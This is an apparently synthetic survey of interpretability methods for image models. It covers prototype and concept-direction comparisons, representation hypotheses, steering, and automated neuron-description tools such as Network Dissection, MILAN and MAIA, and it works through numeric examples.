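Ma et al. and Pach et al. both tested their displays on people, using a task modelled on HIVE, a 2022 framework for evaluating visual explanations. Ma et al. cite HIVE as evidence that the similarities prototype networks find differ from those people see. As in EPIC's two-class test, participants had to choose which of the network's two most likely classes it had predicted, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They saw the prototypes for both classes but not the scores.

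Ma and colleagues ran two surveys using ten bird photographs. They collected 50 responses through an online marketplace for small tasks and removed one from each survey. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while those who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

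In the study by Pach and colleagues, 60 participants, half for each network, answered ten questions each, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Accuracy was 60.0% with PIP-Net's prototypes and 67.9% with LucidPPN's. This difference is less certain (p = 0.044), and separating colour from shape may not fully explain it, because LucidPPN's display also matched the same body parts across species and marked them on a drawing of a bird.

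The two studies used different photographs and participants, so the difference between 67.9% and 62.1% doesn't show that LucidPPN's display is better. Even with the improved display, people in both studies chose the wrong class about a third of the time or more. Participants in both studies also didn't have to identify which property had produced a match. They could have chosen the right species from its general appearance while believing that a prototype for red feet stood for webbed feet.

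## Comparing activations by projection or by distance

A concept direction and a prototype are both vectors in activation space, so the same vector could serve as either. They differ in how users compare a new activation with them. For a direction, the usual score is the **projection**, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. For a prototype, the usual score is the distance between the activation and the prototype. The choice of score can change which images look like the best examples of a concept.

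### Three activations, two rankings

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. The direction for stripes is *v* = (1, 0), and the prototype for stripes is *p* = (2, 0), which lies on the same line. For an activation *a*, the projection is *v · a* and the distance is *‖a − p‖*:

| Activation | Projection | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

By projection, (6, 0) is the most striped and the other two are tied. By distance, (2, 0.5) is the best match and (6, 0) is the worst.

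The projection doesn't depend on the second number, because *v* has a zero there, so even (2, 300) has the same projection as (2, 3). The distance depends on every dimension, so an activation can be a poor match because of something unrelated to stripes. The projection also has no upper limit, whereas the smallest possible distance is 0. The top-activating images for a direction therefore tend to be extreme cases, while the images nearest to a prototype are typical ones.

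### When the two measures agree

Expanding the squared distance shows how it is related to the projection:

*‖a − p‖² = ‖a‖² − 2 a · p + ‖p‖²*

The last term is the same for every activation. If all the activations have the same length, the first term is constant too, and only *a · p* can change the ranking. Since *p* points along *v*, the two measures then rank the activations identically.

Dividing each activation in the table by its own length gives (0.97, 0.24), (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.83). The projections become 0.97, 1 and 0.55, and the distances become 1.06, 1 and 1.67, so both measures rank the activations in the same order. By distance, the scaling moves (6, 0) from last place to first. Cosine similarity has the same effect because it ignores length. Whether that is desirable depends on whether an activation's length carries information about the image.

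You can't tell from a method's name whether it compares activations by projection or by distance. AMP, the classifier by Jia and colleagues, has "prototypes" but scores patches against them with a squared dot product, so doubling a patch vector quadruples its score. ProtoPNet uses distance, so doubling a patch vector could move it away from its prototype.

### Two prototypes make a direction

The two measures also meet in a CAV computed as a difference of means, the kind that FastCAV produces. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, compute their CAVs this way:

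*v = μ₊ − μ₋*

Here *μ₊* is the mean activation of image regions that show the concept, and *μ₋* is the mean for regions that show other concepts. Each mean is a prototype in the sense of a cluster centre, and the CAV is the arrow from one to the other. To see which prototype is nearer to an activation, the user can subtract the squared distances:

*‖a − μ₋‖² − ‖a − μ₊‖² = 2 v · a + ‖μ₋‖² − ‖μ₊‖²*

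The *‖a‖²* term cancels, leaving a projection plus a constant. Choosing the nearer prototype is therefore linear classification, with a flat boundary halfway between the two means.

If *μ₊* is (2, 0) and *μ₋* is (0, 0), the three activations from the table score 4, 20 and 4. These scores are calculated from distances, but they rank the activations the same way projection does. The activation (6, 0) is far from the striped mean but even farther from the other mean. An activation can therefore score high without resembling either set of examples.

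Elisha and colleagues limit this effect when they map a concept over an image. They divide each score by the score of the positive mean and cap the result at 1. In the example, all three activations would score 1, so (6, 0) would not outrank the others, but the score would not distinguish (2, 0.5) from (2, 3).

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, also treats a CAV as an arrow from one concept's activations to another's. As an alternative, Walker pairs activations on either side of the boundary between two concepts and finds the vector most similar to the arrows connecting these pairs. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the arrow from 6 to 0 was quite unlike the arrow from 7 to 0. Walker suggests this is because turning a 6 into a 0 requires a different change from turning a 7 into a 0. A single point for "0" may then describe the digit better than a single direction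 towards it, though a result from one small network doesn't establish this for larger ones.

### Regions with curved boundaries

Sometimes no flat boundary separates the examples of a concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a classifier trained to distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows. This training doesn't require a flat boundary that separates the two striped animals from the other two.

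Suppose the tigers lie around (1, 1), the zebras around (−1, −1), the lions around (1, −1) and the cows around (−1, 1). No straight line has the tigers and zebras on one side and the lions and cows on the other. With equal numbers of each animal, both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to project onto.

A **concept activation region** is the part of activation space where examples of the concept are denser than other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure this with a function *κ*, which is large for two nearby points and small for distant ones:

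*ρ(a) = average κ(a, striped example) − average κ(a, plain example)*

With *κ = exp(−d²)*, where *d* is the distance, a new activation at (0.8, 0.9) has a closeness of 0.95 to the tigers, almost 0 to the zebras, 0.03 to the lions and 0.04 to the cows. The average closeness is about 0.48 for the striped animals and 0.03 for the others. The difference, calculated before rounding, is about 0.44, so the activation falls in the striped region. In practice, a fitted classifier uses the same idea but needs only some of the examples for each calculation.

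This is a compromise between the two forms. The user supplies labelled examples, as for a CAV, but each one acts like a small prototype. On bird photographs, digits and heartbeat recordings, the regions classified new examples more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall in the region. Across bird species and attributes, this share correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images showing the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours the regions because TCAV measures whether a concept raises the class score, not how often the concept appears. For example, a model might ignore black wings when it classifies crows, even though every crow has them.

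A curved boundary is more flexible, but it has no single perpendicular vector for the user to add or subtract. The added flexibility may also be unnecessary. In a test on prostate cancer records, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a flat boundary and recognized the cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

### Two hypotheses about how models store concepts

A direction or a region can fit the examples without matching how the model organizes its activations. According to the **linear representation hypothesis**, an activation is a weighted sum of a few concept directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis as three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at a time.

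Projections are useful because the concept directions are nearly perpendicular. If an activation contains 3 units of stripes and 2 units of grass, and the two directions have a dot product of 0.05, the projection onto stripes is 3 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.1, so the grass adds only 0.1. This account sets no limit on how strong a concept can be.

Fel and colleagues propose the **Minkowski representation hypothesis**, which replaces directions with **archetypes**. These are landmark points that belong to groups, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of weighted averages of archetypes, one from each of a few groups. The weights in each average are never negative and add up to 1.

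Suppose the animal archetypes are a rabbit at (4, 0) and a fox at (0, 0), and the colour archetypes are brown at (0, 2) and white at (0, 0). An animal that is three-quarters rabbit and half brown has the activation:

*0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 0) = (3, 1)*

The possible mixtures fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high. (Adding every point of one shape to every point of another is called a Minkowski sum.) No activation can be more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype, which is at one end of the rectangle. The concept "rabbit" is the region around that end.

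The main theoretical argument is based on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, again with weights that add up to 1, and the model adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that these sums have the form the hypothesis requires. But the averaged vectors differ from image to image, and transformers also contain layers that don't take averages, so the proof doesn't establish that a whole layer has one fixed set of archetypes.

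### Directions anchored to real activations

Archetypal SAEs represent each activation as a sum of directions, as in the linear view, but each direction is an average of real activations, so it also marks a point near the data, like a prototype. For large datasets, Fel and colleagues first reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres and learn averages of those.

The directions in the dictionary stay close to the data, but the weights in the final sum have no upper limit, so a weighted direction can lie far from any real activation. For example, if the dictionary contains (2, 0), a weight of 3 produces (6, 0), even if the data has no activations near that point.

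Fel and colleagues tested whether anchoring helps by making collages of four different objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checking whether single dictionary entries could detect each object. On activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, average accuracy was 95% with archetypal SAEs and 81% with a common type of ordinary SAE. The ordinary result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The dictionaries also had exactly one entry per object, which users can't arrange with real photographs.

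### What a dictionary of 32,000 concepts revealed

For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues trained a much larger archetypal dictionary on DINOv2, with 32,000 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each patch or special token could use about eight of them. The dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations, which fits the linear view well. The directions were also spread over many neurons, as that view predicts.

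But the directions were not as close to right angles as they could have been. Fel and colleagues calculated that 32,000 directions can fit into this space with no overlap above 0.066, where 1 means identical directions. The learned directions formed clusters. The directions most important for finding the outlines of objects, for example, were unusually similar to one another. This is evidence against a strict version of the linear hypothesis, but the clusters may partly result from the method. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, a measure of similarity within the dictionary was 0.97 for an archetypal SAE and 0.73 for an ordinary one.

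Some pairs of directions were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs break the rule about right angles, but they fit easily with a linear account because the SAE's weights can't be negative, so representing both ends of one axis takes two entries. A search for related concepts by cosine similarity could miss these pairs, since their similarity is close to −1.

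Three directions were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. This contradicts the idea that every concept is rarely active. The linear view needs only a small change to allow for a few directions that are always active among many that are active occasionally.

Fel and colleagues also examined the patch vectors of single images without the dictionary. A few dimensions captured most of the variation, and the vectors changed smoothly between neighbouring patches across objects. By the last layers, position information had shrunk to two dimensions, and removing it did not destroy the smooth pattern. Mixtures of archetypes could produce these results, but so could a linear model, because one photograph contains only a few concepts and its patches would need only a few directions.

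They then looked for more specific signs of archetypes:

- **Paths between patches.** Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly left the data, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. The second result is unsurprising, since these paths consist of real vectors. A single Minkowski sum like the rectangle above also contains every straight line between its points, so the gaps need another explanation. One possibility is that different patches use different groups of archetypes. A linear model with few active directions would leave gaps too.
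- **Rebuilding patches.** Averages of about ten archetypes per image rebuilt patch vectors with a lower error than the SAE. This shows that weighted averages can work well within an image, but ten points tailored to one image have an easier task than a dictionary shared by all images.
- **Groups of archetypes.** Some archetypes tended to be active together, as they would if the model stored concepts in groups. Ordinary associations between concepts could have the same effect.

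Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that other mechanisms could explain it. Independent tests of the Minkowski hypothesis are still hard to find. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) presents the hypothesis as a refinement of the linear view, with a yellow metallic taxi as its example, but does not test it.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) also criticise the linear hypothesis in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that its three conditions are at most necessary, because a dictionary could satisfy all of them and still contain directions that mean nothing to people. They also cite work on concepts that interact or that need several dimensions each. This criticism doesn't favour archetypes, since a neatly defined region could be just as hard to interpret.

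### Steering along a line or towards a point

Adding a concept to an activation to change the model's behaviour is called **steering**. With a direction, the user calculates *a + tv* and chooses the strength *t*. With an archetype, the user calculates *a + t(p − a)*, where *t* goes from 0 to 1. Starting from (0, 3), with the same *v* and *p* as before, the results are:

| Change | New activation | Projection | Distance from *p* |
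|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | 0 | 3.6 |
| Add 2*v* | (2, 3) | 2 | 3.0 |
| Add 6*v* | (6, 3) | 6 | 5.0 |
| Move halfway to *p* | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Move all the way to *p* | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Adding *v* brings the activation closer to the archetype at first, but adding too much overshoots and leaves it farther away than it started. The activation's projection keeps rising throughout, so the user can't detect the overshoot from it. Moving towards *p* has a natural stopping point at *p* itself. For an activation that starts at (6, 0), the two methods go in opposite directions.

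Fel and colleagues illustrate this consequence with a diagram and suggest that it could explain why the benefits of steering often level off or reverse when researchers steer too strongly. Overshooting can also happen if concepts are directions rather than archetypes, because steering very strongly creates activations that the later layers never received in training. A user can reduce the risk by stopping at the average projection of real images that show the concept.

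Moving all the way to a prototype also has a drawback, because it replaces the whole activation. In the example, the second number falls from 3 to 0, although it might have represented the animal's colour or position. On the Minkowski view, the user should change only the mixture within one group. To turn the activation (3, 1) fully into a rabbit, the user would move it to (4, 1), which leaves the animal's colour unchanged.

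That requires knowing the groups, which may not be identifiable from one layer's activations. The rectangle of animals and colours could equally come from a single group with four archetypes: brown rabbit, white rabbit, brown fox and white fox. Moving towards "brown rabbit" would then change the colour as well as the animal. Fel and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them.

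## Writing a text description of a neuron

After a user finds an important unit, someone still has to work out what it responds to. A layer can have thousands of units, so researchers have built programs that write text descriptions of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a description as a readable approximation of the function that turns an input into the unit's activation. The description should cover both the inputs that activate the unit and those that don't.

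Most of the programs follow the same steps:

1. Run a set of probe images through the network.
2. Record the unit's activation for each image, or for each position in it.
3. Propose words that might describe the images with high activations.
4. Choose the words that fit best.

Methods for describing a neuron in text differ mainly in where the words come from, which can be a fixed list, a model that generates text, or an agent that also makes its own test images. One example of how much this matters is unit 483, a channel in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into scenes, such as "kitchen" or "coast". Papers on this topic usually call a channel a neuron.

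### Matching the neuron with labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the first automated method. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show an object, part, material or colour, but labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

The method finds the highest 0.5% of the neuron's activations, over all positions in all images, and enlarges the activation grid to the size of the image. This gives a mask that shows where the neuron is strongly active. The method then compares the mask with the labelled area for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

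*IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area*

If the mask covers 100 pixels, the label "water" covers 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

That cut-off is low partly because the masks are small. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and water covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every pixel in the mask shows water. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron responds to only some kinds of water, or that water is common.

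Bau and colleagues asked people whether each neuron's label described 15 images with the active regions highlighted. They used only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the labels, compared with 82% of the human descriptions, because Broden has few labels for the simple colours and textures that early layers detect.

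A method that uses a fixed list of concepts can only describe a neuron with concepts on that list. If the neuron responds to something else, the method gives it a poor score or a related word. For example, it labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, get more out of the same labels by combining them into logical formulas. For unit 483, they found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single labels, keeps the ten best, extends each with another label, and repeats. With invented pixel counts and a mask of 100 pixels, the scores might develop like this:

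| Formula | Pixels covered | Pixels shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| water OR river | 260 | 80 | 80/280 = 0.29 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 75 | 75/135 = 0.56 |

Excluding blue loses five pixels of the mask but removes 145 pixels of water where the neuron is inactive. This can raise the score because the score depends on labelled pixels outside the mask as well as inside it. Someone who saw only the top-activating images might notice the water without realizing that blue water has no effect.

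Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, since the search can always keep a shorter formula if it scores better. The 1,105 labels that Mu and Andreas used can also be combined in threes in more than 200 million ways, so some formulas could fit by chance. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

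Longer formulas can correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labeled unit 106 a "bullring" detector, but its longer formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds. Another neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a person had to infer the concept from three things that have them.

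The step-by-step search can also miss the best formula by discarding its beginning too early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that guarantees the highest IoU possible with the available labels. The mask contains only the strongest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each.

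### Replacing the labelled pixels with CLIP

Labelling pixels by hand is expensive, so *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each probe image. The user can supply any images and any list of words, though the usual list is the 20,000 most common English words.

CLIP computes the similarity between each word and each image. The method then picks the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's average activations. On a ResNet-50, the method labelled all the neurons in five layers in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

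The result depends heavily on how the method compares the two lists. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the neurons in a ResNet-50's final layer, each of which stands for a known class, and used the 1,000 class names as the word list. The method named 15.9% of the neurons correctly with cosine similarity over all the images, and 95.0% with a measure that considers only the 100 top-activating images. Hidden neurons are harder to label because they needn't correspond to any word on the list. Oikarinen and Weng inspected 500 of them and considered 65.5% of the labels a good match.

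CLIP-Dissect can identify concepts that are missing from the probe images. Using small photographs that included no dogs, it identified the right breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. Presumably some of the images resembled a breed closely enough for both CLIP and the neuron to respond to them. This helps when the probe images are limited, but it also means the images shown beside a label may not contain the labelled concept.

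Oikarinen and Weng appear to label unit 483 "kayaking", where Network Dissection gives "water". This is probably the same neuron, since their network has the same design and training data as Mu and Andreas's. One possible reason for the difference is that CLIP compares the word with the whole photograph, so a kayak can determine the label even if the neuron is active only on the water around it. A label chosen from a list of single words also can't be as specific as "water that isn't blue". The labels are less reliable for subjects that CLIP recognizes poorly, such as astronomical images.

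### Choosing a phrase because it is specific

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which generates phrases instead of choosing from a list. It starts with the 15 images that most activate a neuron and marks the regions where the neuron is active.

To learn how people describe such regions, MILAN's developers collected image sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. They showed each set to three people, who wrote down what the regions had in common. They then trained two models on the answers. The first estimates *p(d | E)*, the probability that a person would use the description *d* for the regions *E*. The second estimates *p(d)*, the probability that a person would use it for any neuron at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest score:

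*score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)*

With *λ* = 1, this is the **pointwise mutual information** between the description and the regions. It is high if people would use the phrase much more often for these regions than for others. Here are two candidates for unit 483, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Description | *p(d \| E)* | *p(d)* | Score, *λ* = 1 | Score, *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
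| outdoor scenes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −1.80 |
| muddy water | 0.04 | 0.002 | 3.00 | −1.98 |

With *λ* = 1, "muddy water" scores highest by a wide margin, because it is 20 times as likely for these regions as in general. But the full penalty also discourages ordinary words like "the", which leads to clumsy sentences, so MILAN uses *λ* = 0.2. "Outdoor scenes" then scores slightly higher than "muddy water". At this setting, a phrase that is 40 times rarer in general than another can outscore it only if it is at least about half as likely as the other for these regions.

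This weak penalty may help explain why MILAN sometimes gives vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns". It also described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. Its best descriptions were more specific than those from any list. For example, it found a neuron for "splashes of water". It can also describe relations, as with a neuron that responds to grass only when animals are nearby.

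MILAN was trained on descriptions that a particular group of people wrote for neurons in particular networks. *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on tasks those descriptions don't cover. On a measure of textual similarity, MILAN's output matched human descriptions of neurons more closely than the output of Network Dissection or the logical formulas did. *DeViL* (2023), a later method trained on the same human descriptions, scored 0.382 on that measure, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

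But such scores are hard to interpret. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that labeling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any real method did. They suspect that people's answers varied so much that a generic word was the safest match.

### Captions, summaries and synthetic images

Bai and colleagues built Describe-and-Dissect from ready-made models, so it needs neither a word list nor human descriptions. They first add crops of the most active regions to the probe images, so that a small detail can get its own caption. An image captioning model then describes each top-activating image, and the language model GPT-3.5 summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions.

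For unit 483, the captions might be "a man paddling a kayak", "a stream in a forest" and "a river with muddy banks". Two of the five candidates might then be "rivers and streams" and "kayaking". An image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron.

Suppose the best five pictures for "rivers and streams" rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and those for "kayaking" rank 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The average of the squared ranks is 19 for "rivers and streams" and 58 for "kayaking", so "rivers and streams" does better on this measure. The final score also depends on how closely the generated pictures resemble the original top-activating images, so "kayaking" can still come out ahead overall.

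In a survey on a ResNet-50, raters scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 and chose the best of four for each neuron:

| Method | Average rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% |

The raters saw only the ten top-activating images, so they couldn't tell whether a description also fit images that leave the neuron inactive. In a separate test, the synthetic images raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97. But the synthetic images are mainly meant to rule out coincidences in the original images, and raters who saw only the originals couldn't judge whether this had worked.

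Captions describe what is in a picture, so even ten captions of brown rivers are unlikely to mention that none of the water is blue. Finding that out requires images for contrast. Bai and colleagues describe an earlier method, FALCON, that looks for images that resemble the top-activating ones but barely activate the neuron. For unit 483, these might be photographs of blue lakes. "Water" and "boat" would fit both groups, while "muddy" would fit only the top-activating images. This works only if the probe images include such contrasting examples. Bai and colleagues also object that FALCON relies on small crops, which can hide a concept that involves the whole scene, and that it gives single words instead of sentences.

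### An agent that tests its own guesses

If the probe images don't include a useful contrast, a program can make one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on a model that handles both images and text. As Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains, the model, originally GPT-4V, receives a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" and a description of its tools. It writes short programs that use these tools to look up top-activating images, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's activation on them. It then uses the results to decide what to try next.

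If MAIA started with the guess "kayaking" for unit 483, it might run these tests. The activations are invented:

| Test image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Kayak on a brown river | 8 |
| Kayak on a lawn | 1 |
| Brown river without a kayak | 7 |
| The same river, recoloured blue | 2 |

The second and third images rule out the kayak, and the fourth shows that colour matters. MAIA could then conclude that the neuron responds to water that isn't blue, which neither a caption nor a single word had conveyed.

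MIT CSAIL, which developed both MILAN and MAIA, considers descriptions from models such as MILAN mainly a source of hypotheses, because these models use a limited set of inputs and don't test causes. To check MAIA against known answers, its developers built artificial neurons from a concept detector whose target they could specify in words. They report that MAIA's descriptions of real neurons were comparable to those of human experts.

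An agent can still miss the right answer if it never tries the decisive test or if the image generator can't produce the images for it. An edit may also change more than intended. For example, recolouring a river could alter its reflections, and the neuron might be detecting those.

Later agents keep the same basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies a MAIA-style agent to SAE units, with a shorter prompt for models that users run themselves. The agent should try only one to three pictures or edits at a time, and after 25 rounds it must give a description and a short label. At 25 rounds each, a dictionary of 8,192 units would take more than 200,000 rounds, so users may want to reserve agents for the units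 that matter most.

### What current models see when they write

General-purpose multimodal models can now describe a neuron directly from the images that activate it, without a separate captioning step. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to describe neurons in LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They cover each image with a mask that is more transparent where the neuron is more active. They use a mask rather than a list of LLaVA's activations because the two models divide images into pieces differently.

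LLaVA processes both words and image patches, and Xu and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to words, mainly to patches, or to both. One neuron responded to patches showing doughnuts and to text about them. A description based only on images would be incomplete for such a neuron. To check descriptions of visual neurons, they have a segmentation model predict the active patches from the description alone.

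Chiaburu and colleagues also describe SAE units in vision models. They divide each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every square. A language model then receives the captions from five top-activating images and the unit's activation in each square, scaled from 0 to 10. This lets it compare squares within the same image. If the squares with riverbank score 9 and those with sky score 0, the description shouldn't mention sky.

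The language model isn't given the pictures, so it can't recover anything the captions leave out. The size of the grid also strongly affects the descriptions, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. A small square might show only a dark curve where a larger one would show a wheel.

Medical images are harder to describe because they require specialised vocabulary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two vision models' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images. From each SAE unit's 20 top-activating images, they selected five that differed as much as possible, which makes it easier to see what the images share. MedGemma, a medical multimodal model, then wrote a description based on those five images and data about the scan and the patient.

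A second copy of MedGemma received the same five images and had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 units from DINOv3, a general vision model, and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, a biomedical one. Guessing would get about 20 right. The test was fairly easy, since Wesp and colleagues had chosen the 100 units whose images were most consistent in the organs they showed. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen units, so many could have been about a different part of the body. If all five images come from elderly patients, MedGemma could also write "elderly" based on the patient data, without detecting any sign of age in the images.

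The dataset contained only normal anatomy, so the test doesn't show whether MedGemma can describe units that respond to disease. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Hyland, 2025) reports automated descriptions of SAE units in MAIRA-2, a radiology model. These descriptions include diseases, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, as well as pacemakers and tubes. The paper also reports practical and methodological difficulties.

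### What words let the user do

Unlike a set of example images, descriptions can be searched by keyword. A search of MILAN's descriptions found neurons that respond to text in images. Deleting those neurons from a classifier that had learned to rely on misleading text made it more accurate on images where the text no longer matched the class.

The search can also go from words to images. Wesp and colleagues gave a language model the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient". The model selected SAE units with matching descriptions, and the program retrieved images that activated those units. It found CT images of the abdomen with DINOv3's units but images of the chest with BiomedParse's. This was a single query, and Wesp and colleagues say searching by age still needs work.

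Descriptions also make neurons easier to compare, although coarse ones can make different neurons look the same. When each neuron in Mu and Andreas's network was given a single label, 15 of the 512 were labeled "pool table". With formulas of up to three labels, 97% of the descriptions were unique.

A specific description can also be tested. For unit 483, "NOT blue" implies that changing the colour of the water will matter, whereas "water" and "kayaking" do not. The unit contributes strongly to the scene class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the network's output changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so the bias against blue water probably comes from the training photographs.

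Bai and colleagues ran a similar check on a network that classifies satellite images by land use. Their method described 42% of the neurons in one layer as related to fishing, which seems implausible for this task, and removing all of them had no effect on accuracy. The probe images included ordinary photographs, so the description may be correct for those photographs even if the neurons play no part in classifying satellite images. Removing the 30% of neurons described as "pink" or "purple" reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. These neurons clearly matter, but the test doesn't show that those colours are the reason. To find out, the user would have to change the colours in the satellite images and measure the neurons' activations again.

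## Describing groups of images and embeddings in words

A text description can also cover a group of images or an **embedding**, the whole vector that a model computes for one image. This helps when nobody knows which neuron to look at. For example, a hospital may know that its X-ray classifier sometimes fails and want a phrase that describes the X-rays it fails on.

### Naming the images a model gets wrong

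Some classifiers for collapsed lungs have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. They often make mistakes on patients without a drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, call such a group a slice, and their method finds and names slices in three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, or a similar model trained on medical images and text, turns each image into a vector.
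2. **Slice.** A Gaussian mixture groups the vectors, as PCX does with relevance vectors, but each cloud also has its own probabilities for the true class and the predicted class. Images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way therefore tend to end up together.
3. **Describe.** The method subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the average vector of the slice. It then picks the phrase whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

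The subtraction stops the method from repeating the class name. Suppose the average is (3, 2) for a slice of bird photographs and (3, 0.5) for all bird photographs. The phrase vectors are (1, 0) for "bird" and (0, 1) for "cage". Without the subtraction, "bird" scores 3 and "cage" scores 2. The difference between the averages is (0, 1.5), so with the subtraction "bird" scores 0 and "cage" scores 1.5.

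Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known slices, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model failed. Domino missed most of the slices, so a result that lists no worrying groups isn't evidence that none exist.

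### Describing how two sets differ

Domino chooses from a list of phrases prepared in advance. VisDiff, introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has a language model write the phrases. It compares two sets of images and looks for a description that is true more often in the first set than in the second.

To describe how two sets of images differ, VisDiff captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes phrases for the differences based on the captions. The method repeats this with new samples. Since a phrase may fit only the sampled images, CLIP then measures its similarity to every image in both sets. The phrase's score is the probability that a random image from the first set is more similar to it than a random image from the second. If two images in the first set have similarities of 0.30 and 0.26, and two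 in the second have 0.28 and 0.20, the image from the first set has the higher similarity in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets from web searches, with 100 images per set:

| Difficulty | Example of a difference | Top description | Best of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
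| Medium | SUVs or sedans on the road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | People practising yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |

GPT-4 graded the answers and gave half credit for partial matches. Its grades correlated with people's at 0.80. The sets were also cleaner than most real ones, since every image was meant to show the difference.

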